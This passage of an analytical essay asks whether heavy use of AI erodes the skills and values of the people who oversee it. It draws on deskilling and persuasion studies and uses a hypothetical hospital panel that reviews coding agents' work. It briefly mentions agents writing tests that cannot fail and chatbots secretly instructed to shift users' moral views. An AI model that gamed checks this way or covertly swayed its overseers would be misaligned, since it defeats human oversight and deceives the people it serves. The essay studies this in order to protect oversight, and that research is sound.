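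Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and doctors look for them with a camera in a procedure called a colonoscopy. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be anywhere from under 2 to over 10 percentage points.

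A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the busier schedule could have lowered detection. He also asked whether doctors with 27 years' experience could really lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits.

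The patients also differed, but adjusting for their age and sex did not remove the drop. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before they had AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look too good because the doctors working without it had already got worse. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

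A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, June 2026). Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from their rate before AI.

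After the AI was gone, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69. The two studies counted different growths, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be temporary. It may also be that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, which wasn't helping them.

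A third study complicates the explanation about timing. Its doctors used AI for some procedures and not for others, as in Poland, yet their detection did not decline. Its researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) reports that the doctors who were best at detection kept their improvement when they worked without AI. But the study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over that time anyway.

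In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less alarming interpretation of that study. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to them and other critics, describing their Polish study as hypothesis-generating.

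If the problem is a lapsed habit, the hospital's engineers could probably recover after some time away from agents. But the hospital asks for their verdict during ordinary work, when they are in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day with the AI off.

### Not learning the skill in the first place

The Polish doctors had learned their skill long before the AI arrived. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Anthropic studied 52 mostly junior software engineers as they learned to use Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. All of them already knew Python. Everyone built two features with Trio, and one group had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. All the engineers knew a quiz would follow.

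The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill people most need to judge AI-written software. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic suspects that the group without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them alone.

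Some people learned well with the assistant. Those who asked it to explain its code or the ideas behind it averaged at least 65% on the quiz, while those who left most of the writing or debugging to it averaged under 40%. But they chose how to use it, so the better engineers may have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny, and the quiz came right after the task.

A larger study of school students found similar results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor designed to give hints, or without AI (Knowledge at Wharton). *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%, but that on a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI.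 Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the guidance seems to have prevented the harm without adding any lasting benefit.

A hospital that judged its engineers by the work they produce with agents could make the same mistake as a school that looked only at the practice scores. To find out what the engineers can still do alone, the hospital would have to take the agents away for a while.

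People who lose AI help can do worse than people who never had it, even when they have had no time to forget anything. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, those who had been given AI solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for those who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When they repeated the experiment and instead screened participants with a test taken before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

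Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so something else must have changed. Liu and colleagues think people had come to expect immediate answers and were less willing to struggle. In the first experiment, those who had used AI skipped more of the final problems, but in the second the overall difference was too small to be conclusive. Being less willing to struggle would matter for a reviewer, because finding a flaw in the permissions can take hours of looking at code that seems fine.

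### When people keep what they learned

Using AI does not always leave people worse off once they lose it. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose software suggested replies during live chats. With the suggestions, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the software went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. They may have learned from seeing how customers reacted to good replies.

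*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

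Few researchers have tested the kind of checking that a panel does. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, discusses a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true. They did better while the AI was helping. When they judged new claims without it immediately afterwards, their accuracy declined from week to week, but the study had no group without AI, so the decline might have happened anyway. Trattner recommends comparing people who practise with AI both to people who don't practise and to people who practise without it. The second comparison matters more for the hospital, because its panel could spend the same hours reviewing code by hand.

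Together, the experiments suggest that people lose or fail to gain skill mainly when AI does the part of the work they would have learned from. Engineers may well keep their skills if they ask an agent why it changed a permission, but may lose them if they only check that the tests pass.

### Who would still agree to work without AI?

If heavy use of AI can weaken the skills needed to judge its work, experts who still work without it become more valuable. They are also getting harder to find. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers (METR, 2026). Its first study had found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools. It began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR decided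 at random whether they could use AI on each one.

More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks developers declined mainly because they now expected more from AI.

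These refusals biased the results. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new ones 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks likely to gain most from AI were missing. The developers who refused objected to giving up AI for half their tasks, while members of an unexposed panel would have to give it up entirely.

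People who avoid AI even when it is available can be unusual in other ways. In the second fractions experiment, 37 people in the AI group said they had not used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group, which also worked without AI, solved 77%. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups on the first test. Whatever made the 37 decline the help may also have made them more careful or determined.

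Non-users may differ in their values too. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. About two thirds had never used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, and they tended to cite authenticity and validity as reasons. Someone who avoids AI because they care about authenticity may also be stricter than average about code that nobody has read.

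This kind of selection could make a panel report value drift where there is none. Suppose half of the hospital's 100 engineers give the harm from leaks a weight of 1, and the other half give it 0.6. Then 30 of the stricter engineers and 45 of the others take up coding agents, and nobody's values change. The 25 who still work by hand have an average weight of 0.92, and the 75 who use agents have an average of 0.76. With the earlier benefit of 5 and harm of 6, the groups score the rewrite as follows:

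Non-users: 5 − 0.92 × 6 = −0.52

Users: 5 − 0.76 × 6 = 0.44

A panel drawn from the non-users would reject a change that the users approve. The same split would also appear if AI had made the users care less about privacy. But the engineers' average weight was 0.8 before any of them had used an agent, so as a whole they would have narrowly approved the change even then.

If everyone wrote down their weights before the agents arrived, the hospital could check whether the gap had changed, not just how big it was. It would also have to track who leaves the panel. Members who take up AI can't stay, and if they tend to worry less about leaks than the others, the panel will get stricter with each departure even though nobody on it has changed their mind.

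### Paid judges who use AI anyway

For questions that don't require expertise, the hospital could recruit members of the public. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a February survey that 38% of employed US adults used chatbots for tasks at work, so a majority did not. Researchers often recruit through Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but participants working from home can ask a chatbot for answers.

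The share of survey participants who use AI to answer depends heavily on where they are recruited. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in all and found that under 10% of those on Prolific and over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk gave AI-assisted answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study of responses from 13 companies. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies contained text probably not written by a person, but about 16% of 400 responses from the thirteenth looked suspicious. Prolific paid for that study and built its detection tool.

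*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched chat histories donated by 408 weekly ChatGPT users with the work they had submitted on Prolific. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few workers, but the people who had commissioned the work routinely approved them. Workers with something to hide may have been less willing to donate their histories, and the histories would not show use of other companies' chatbots.

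Researchers who pay online workers for written answers often can't tell when the workers used AI. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four of them had noticed AI-written answers, usually because of the style or because the worker had finished suspiciously fast. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

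Even a low rate of secret use would be a problem for a small panel. If one person in ten uses AI, the chance that a panel of thirty contains no users is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The hospital could keep AI out of the answers by having its panel meet in a room without phones, but the members may still have been exposed to AI before the meeting.

### Influence that arrives secondhand

In some fields, even people who don't use AI will find it hard to avoid reading text written with it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), which was written with AI assistance, cites an estimate that AI was used in writing at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. At that rate, a retired doctor on the panel who read twenty of that year's abstracts, chosen at random, would have about a 95% chance of reading at least one written with AI.

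It is much less certain how much such reading changes people. The podcast vocabulary that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno mention could come from speakers who use chatbots themselves, from scripts written with AI, or from people who picked up the words from others. Only the last would show that the influence had spread to non-users. To find out, researchers would need recordings of the same people from before and after chatbots became common, and would need to know that the speakers had never used one. Even then, new vocabulary would not show that people cared any less about privacy.

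More than vocabulary could spread this way, though. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which language models changed the meaning of a text even when asked only to edit it lightly, and other work on how the models can suppress underrepresented perspectives. If the panel sees patients' privacy complaints only after an AI has tidied them, the complaints may sound less urgent than the patients intended.

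Secondhand influence would make drift look smaller than it is. If the weight the engineers give to harm falls from 1 to 0.5, and two fifths of that change reaches the panel through colleagues, newspapers and reports, the panel's weight falls to 0.8. The hospital then sees a gap of 0.3, although the engineers have moved by 0.5. Selection can make the gap look too large, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

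### What an isolated expert keeps and loses

A security engineer who has never worked with agents can still trace by hand through the permissions code whether a ward clerk could reach another ward's records. But avoiding AI doesn't preserve that skill without practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An engineer who had been retired for the same length of time might have forgotten just as much.

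According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at working out what has failed and what to do next. If programming is similar, a retired engineer might still write code fluently but struggle to explain why someone else's code fails. The hospital would therefore do better to choose panel members who still review software by hand and to give them regular work between verdicts.

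Even an expert in good practice will not know how the job has changed if they have been kept away from AI. Developers told METR that once they had agents, they attempted different kinds of tasks and sometimes wrote different amounts of documentation or tests. Some ran several agents at once. An engineer who left before these changes might take a large set of tests as a sign that a colleague had spent weeks thinking about what could go wrong, when an agent had produced them in minutes.

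Such experts will be difficult to replace. Medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for what happens when trainees rely on AI from the start and never acquire a skill. If the same happens in programming, the hospital may eventually have to train its own panel members to work without AI, and pay them enough to compensate for not gaining the AI experience that other employers want.

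## Does using AI change what judges value?

Training people to work without AI, and paying them to keep doing so, makes sense mainly if AI changes what its users care about. In several recent experiments, researchers measured people's moral or political views before and after they used a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to persuade and others only to help, so the results also give an idea of how much deliberate persuasion it takes to change people's views.

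### Chatbots told to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people with an average age of 23 to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. They discussed another four with a second chatbot that kept the conversation away from morality.

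Average ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, a comparison that included only 26 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but neither group's change over those two weeks was statistically significant. Ratings of the control cases also fell by 0.20 over the whole period. Subtracting the change in the control cases leaves a move towards leniency of 0.47 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later.

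Teng and colleagues also combined the two directions into one index of how far people moved the way the chatbot pushed them. They report effect sizes (d, in standard deviations) of 0.18 right after the conversation and 0.41 two weeks later for the index, and from about 0.7 to more than 2 for the separate directions. These don't match their other statistics, which imply about 0.49 and 0.31 for the index and roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for the separate directions. The changes in the ratings are safer to rely on, though even those are imprecise with so few people.

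The design also makes it easy to mistake chance for persuasion. When people answer the same question twice, unusually high or low answers tend to move towards the middle, and the chatbot always pushed people in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance as the explanation. Having the chatbot push some of the high ratings even higher would have tested this more directly.

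Participants showed no sign of noticing what the chatbot was doing, but nobody seems to have asked them outright. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice, because they found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them. Participants also said how severely they would punish each act, and the overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks. An engineer might likewise come to see a leak as less wrong and still vote to prevent it.

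Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had one chatbot argue from moral rules about what people must never do and another from the consequences for everyone's welfare. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, alone.

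In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone leads to a better result overall, and in the other ten it does not. Someone who considers only consequences would accept the harm in the first ten and reject it in the rest, while someone with a strict rule against harm would reject it in all twenty. If R₁ is the share of the first ten in which a person rejects the harm, and R₂ is the share of the other ten, then

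Consequence-based inclination: U = R₂ − R₁

Rule-based inclination: D = R₁ / (1 − U)

Suppose two people each reject the harm in five of the first ten dilemmas. One also rejects it in nine of the other ten, which gives U = 0.4 and D = 0.83. The other rejects it in only five of those, which gives U = 0 and D = 0.5. The first person scores higher on both inclinations, even though they rejected the harm equally often in the first ten. Each dilemma states what will happen, so participants have little room to change their minds about the facts. A change in their answers is therefore better evidence of a change in values than an engineer's change of mind about a piece of software.

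Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in consequence-based inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the last test used the same dilemmas people had discussed, so some may just have remembered what they had decided.

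In a second experiment, 274 Americans used one of the chatbots or neither, then rated 11 policies that had not come up in the conversations, such as compulsory organ donation and limits on gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which predicted less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no comparable effect. The link between this inclination and willingness to vote is only a correlation, but if it is causal, an assistant could change how engineers judge a new permission without mentioning privacy. It could also make them stricter, so value drift would not necessarily lead to more approvals.

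A chatbot that argues openly does not always change people's opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had some people debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that took the opposite side, while others read a fixed statement of the opposing view. The 266 participants barely changed their opinions, and the chatbot's position shifted more, towards that of the person it was debating. People may have been on their guard because the chatbot openly disagreed with them.

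### Writing help that leans one way

Wei Dai expected some AI owners to change people's values on purpose, but a hospital's assistant could also be slanted without anyone intending to persuade. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied slanted writing help in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, a program suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept or ignore. Afterwards, the opinions of those who saw suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the program's position, on a five-point scale, than the opinions of people who wrote without help. About 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions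 shifted too.

Another group read the program's arguments as a fixed list before writing, which had a weaker effect. If the arguments alone had convinced people, the list should have worked about as well as the suggestions. Williams-Ceci thinks the suggestions made people's writing more biased, and that this affected their attitudes. People may have inferred their beliefs from what they had written, or adjusted their beliefs to match it, but the experiments could not separate these explanations.

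For the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before they wrote about them. The researchers told some participants about the program's bias beforehand and others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. About three quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

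Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified cases with help from a biased AI. Those who had been warned were less likely to repeat the AI's systematic mistake when they later worked alone. But in the third experiment, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was still helping. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. The hospital should probably still warn its engineers, but it can't assume that the warning will protect them.

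### Help that takes no side

In the experiment closest to ordinary assistance, the AI had no position to promote. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner wanted to live. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one.

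Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody had AI help with the first or third dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues mainly looked at how much weight people gave to their own interests compared with their relations to others:

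Personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and nature. The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of questions about each personal value. All four scores are relative to the person's average answer, so someone who rates everything high does not seem to have different priorities from someone who rates everything low.

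After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the group that only read the summary, on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6 (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Researchers have achieved similar effects by deliberately targeting particular values. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, the importance people place on their own success. Their reported concern for others did not fall much. By the next task, the differences between the groups had almost disappeared.

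The shift was similar for all three models. If assistants at work also shift their users in similar ways, the hospital could not detect the shift by comparing engineers who use different assistants. People's opinions of the assistant would not help either, since those who rated it more highly did not shift significantly more. An unexposed panel would be more useful for detecting the shift.

The cause of the shift is unclear. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time to think may have contributed. The comparison group had also read AI-written text, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to reading, not the full difference between using AI and avoiding it. All three dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others, which is not the main conflict in a decision about access permissions.

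### When the verdict comes during the shift

A change in what reviewers value could matter even if it disappears by the next task. An engineer who reviews an agent's work will often ask the assistant about it and then decide straight away, when any change is likely to be largest. Rahman and colleagues make a similar point about people who use AI while making up their minds.

In the hospital example, the engineers approve the rewrite if they give harm a weight below about 0.83. Suppose that talking to the assistant lowers one engineer's weight from 1 to 0.8, so she approves the rewrite, and half an hour later her weight is back to 1. If the hospital asks her that evening how much she minds a leak, she will honestly answer that she minds as much as ever. If this happens with each change she reviews, she may approve dozens that she would otherwise have rejected, without any lasting change in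 her values.

The 0.8 is invented, because nobody knows how to convert a shift on a values questionnaire into a weight for leaked records. Still, the example shows that the timing of the hospital's values survey matters as much as the method. If the hospital surveys the engineers on a training day and finds that they agree with the panel, it has learned little about how they judge at work. To learn that, it should have them judge the shared cases with the assistant open, just after a typical conversation with it.

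### A month of conversation

Short-term shifts could also add up if people use AI every day. In the longest of these experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) worked with OpenAI and asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, and 981 people completed enough of the study to be included.

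Before and after talking with an AI, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those who had discussed personal topics and by 9.5 points among those with no set topic, but fell by 1.2 points among those who kept to non-personal topics.

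That is mildly reassuring about engineers, whose conversations with a coding agent are mostly about code. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is also mildly reassuring. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from a week in December 2025, by their risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. A conversation could do this, for example, if the user relied on Claude to say whether they were a good person. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

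Both results have limits when applied to a reviewer. Asking people whom they would confide in does not measure how much they mind a leak. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, found no case in which a user's values had actually become distorted, but they could look only at single conversations and relied on signs such as expressions of regret. This method could miss an engineer who cares slightly less about unread code after each of a thousand approvals, because the engineer might never write anything alarming.

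### Drift or learning?

A person who changes their mind after using AI may simply have learned something. In two other experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues, people spent five minutes telling either a stranger or an AI about an emotional experience. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. If they then became more willing to confide in an AI, they may have corrected their estimate of how supportive it would be while still wanting the same things from a confidant.

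Sharma and colleagues separate these possibilities with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might give her the false belief that the land is only scrub. Or she might know that it is a forest but give in to pressure to put economic needs first, against her own values. They call the second kind of judgment inauthentic. They do not count every change in behaviour as harmful. If the land really is scrub, learning this may change her mind without distorting her values.

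In the weighted sum, the false belief affects the estimates and the inauthentic judgment affects the weights. But a changed weight is not drift if the judge reached it through reasons she would endorse. An engineer who talks to an assistant about patients who died because a doctor could not open their records may decide that fast access deserves more weight. She could explain this change to a colleague, and would probably stand by it if she learned that the assistant had brought up those cases first.

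By this standard, the writing experiment looks more like drift than learning. People's views shifted even when they accepted no suggestions, and the same arguments had less effect when presented as a list, so the quality of the arguments cannot fully explain the shift. Most participants also firmly denied that the assistant had influenced them, and it is harder to endorse the reasons for a change without knowing what caused it. But participants did not return to their old views after the researchers told them about the bias. They may have decided that the arguments were good anyway, or they may have been told too late to undo the effect.

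Teng's chatbot is a less obvious case. Which side it argued depended on whether a person's first rating was above or below 5, regardless of which view was right. But some of its arguments may still have been good, just as a lawyer hired to argue one side can make a good point. To find out whether participants had learned anything, someone would have to tell them about the chatbot's instructions and ask which arguments they still accepted.

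How long a change in values lasts is not enough to show whether it is drift or learning. People usually retain facts and good reasons until the next task, so the quick fading in Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that participants had not learned anything general about what matters to them. Lyu and colleagues reasonably use persistence to rule out mere politeness towards the chatbot, but a change that lasts for weeks could still be either, because a bad argument that someone has fully accepted can influence them for as long as a good one.

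Regret is also an unreliable test of whether something went wrong. Some of the Claude users sent messages that the chatbot had written for them and later felt that the words were not their own. Their regret is fairly good evidence that something did go wrong. But someone whose values have shifted enough will see nothing to regret. Bob, for example, came to want the conspiracy theories he had once objected to.

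### Deliberation as a standard

Another way to judge a change of opinion is to compare it with how people's opinions change under good conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to consider it properly. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced reading material. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, before answering the survey again.

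*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence. People who disagree about whether taxes should rise may still agree that these polls are a fair way to form a view. Participants usually learn about the subject, and if they change their minds, it is plausibly because they encountered reasons they accept, which is close to what distinguishes learning from drift.

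To apply the standard, Hewitt and colleagues used 65 policy proposals on tax, benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. The proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In the new experiment, 4,088 people gave their opinions on some of the proposals before and after talking to one of six language models. Three quarters talked about the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

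Hewitt and colleagues compared how much average support for each proposal changed after people talked to AI with how much it changed in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both the questions about American politics and those about chatbots. It did not appear among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel, so neither repeating the survey nor merely using a chatbot seems to explain it. The six models had much the same influence, although people liked some far better than others.

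The polls brought people from different parties closer together, but the AI conversations did not. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is no real change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

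Deliberation and talking to AI can change the average opinion by the same amount but affect the gap between parties differently, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose one party starts at 8 and the other at 4. After a deliberative poll, the first falls to 7.5 and the second rises to 5.5, so the overall average rises from 6 to 6.5 and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2. If both parties instead rise by half a point after talking to AI, the average also rises to 6.5, but the gap stays at 4. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that AI and deliberation had the same effect.

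The standard is therefore better for detecting a possible problem than for ruling one out. If a model moved opinions in the opposite direction from deliberation, and especially if this benefited the company that made it, someone should find out why. The model might still be right, for example because it had newer information. Even if the model and deliberation move opinions in the same direction, they may do so in different ways, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. A chatbot that flattered its users into the view people reach by deliberating would match the polls as well as one that informed them.

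Deliberative polls also measure opinions on policy, which depend both on what people think a policy will do and on how much they care about each effect. If someone turns against a tax, the poll cannot show whether they have learned what it costs or come to care less about poor people.

A hospital could still use the method by having some of its unexposed panel spend a weekend discussing patient privacy with patients, doctors and security experts, without AI, and recording their weights before and after. If the engineers' weights had changed in the same direction as the panel's, the hospital would have less reason to treat the engineers' change as drift. The hospital would have more reason to investigate if the panel had become more worried about leaks and the engineers less worried.

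### Who nobody has studied

None of these experiments followed professional overseers through months of ordinary work. Most participants were online volunteers or young adults in a laboratory, and they discussed moral dilemmas, politics or their own lives at the researchers' request. Engineers who approve permissions have training, colleagues, and responsibility for the consequences. Any of these might protect their values, and so might working on a dull subject. But years of daily use could also change their values more than a ten-minute chatbot conversation would.

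Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, doubts that training offers much protection. He describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices altered by researchers. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted it, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on professional judgment. In another experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number they rolled influenced their choice. Both experiments show errors about numbers, which have little to do with values. Requarth also says that no study has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field over time, which is the study he most wants to see.

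To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two equal groups, such a study would need roughly 16/d² people in each. For an effect of 0.4, about the size Rahman and colleagues found, that is 100 per group. The hospital's panel of thirty is far too small, so several hospitals would have to work together.

To test whether using AI agents changes what people value, researchers would need to measure people's values before the agents arrive, then give the agents to some randomly chosen teams months earlier than others. The test cases should state the size of each risk, so that people's answers don't differ just because they estimate the risk differently. It is too late to take the first measurement at companies where AI already writes most of the new code.

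## Can limited exposure preserve both?

The hospital can still record its panel's values now. It then has to teach the members enough about AI to judge what AI produces, without changing what they care about. This may be possible because the experiences that teach people about AI don't always influence their values.

People can learn useful things about coding agents without talking to one, for example by reading that agents sometimes write tests that can't fail. In the experiments on values, conversation and help with writing influenced people more than fixed text did. On questions of fact, quotations helped Jain and colleagues' raters, but wrong verdicts misled them. Christiano's low-bandwidth overseers were less exposed to influence but also learned less, because he limited how much they could read. Limiting the kind of contact instead of the amount might preserve more knowledge.

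Two sets of test cases would show whether an arrangement works. The first measures what members know, using software changes, some with planted faults. Each case in the second lists every consequence and its likelihood, so if members' answers change, they probably weigh the consequences differently than before. The hospital wants scores on the first set to rise while answers to the second stay the same.

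### Briefings by people

In the most cautious design, members never talk to an AI and instead get a briefing that people write and check without using AI. The briefing might describe a dozen real failures of coding agents, show the code, and explain how someone found each fault.

A briefing teaches members only what fits into words, which may not be enough. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) draw on Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's model of skill, in which novices follow explicit rules and people get a feel for a situation only by meeting many like it. A new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it. Some researchers dispute the model, including Fernand Gobet, who thinks it underestimates how much experts analyse. But if it is roughly right,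 members who have only been briefed are still novices. They can follow an instruction to check whether a test could ever fail, but they lack the experience that would make them uneasy about a test that looks slightly odd.

As with the engineers' briefing, the choice of facts can influence readers. To check for this, two people who disagree about agents could each write a briefing from the same records, one for each half of the panel. If the halves then disagree about cases where all the consequences are stated, the briefings have probably passed on their writers' views as well as facts.

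### Using AI for the work but not for advice

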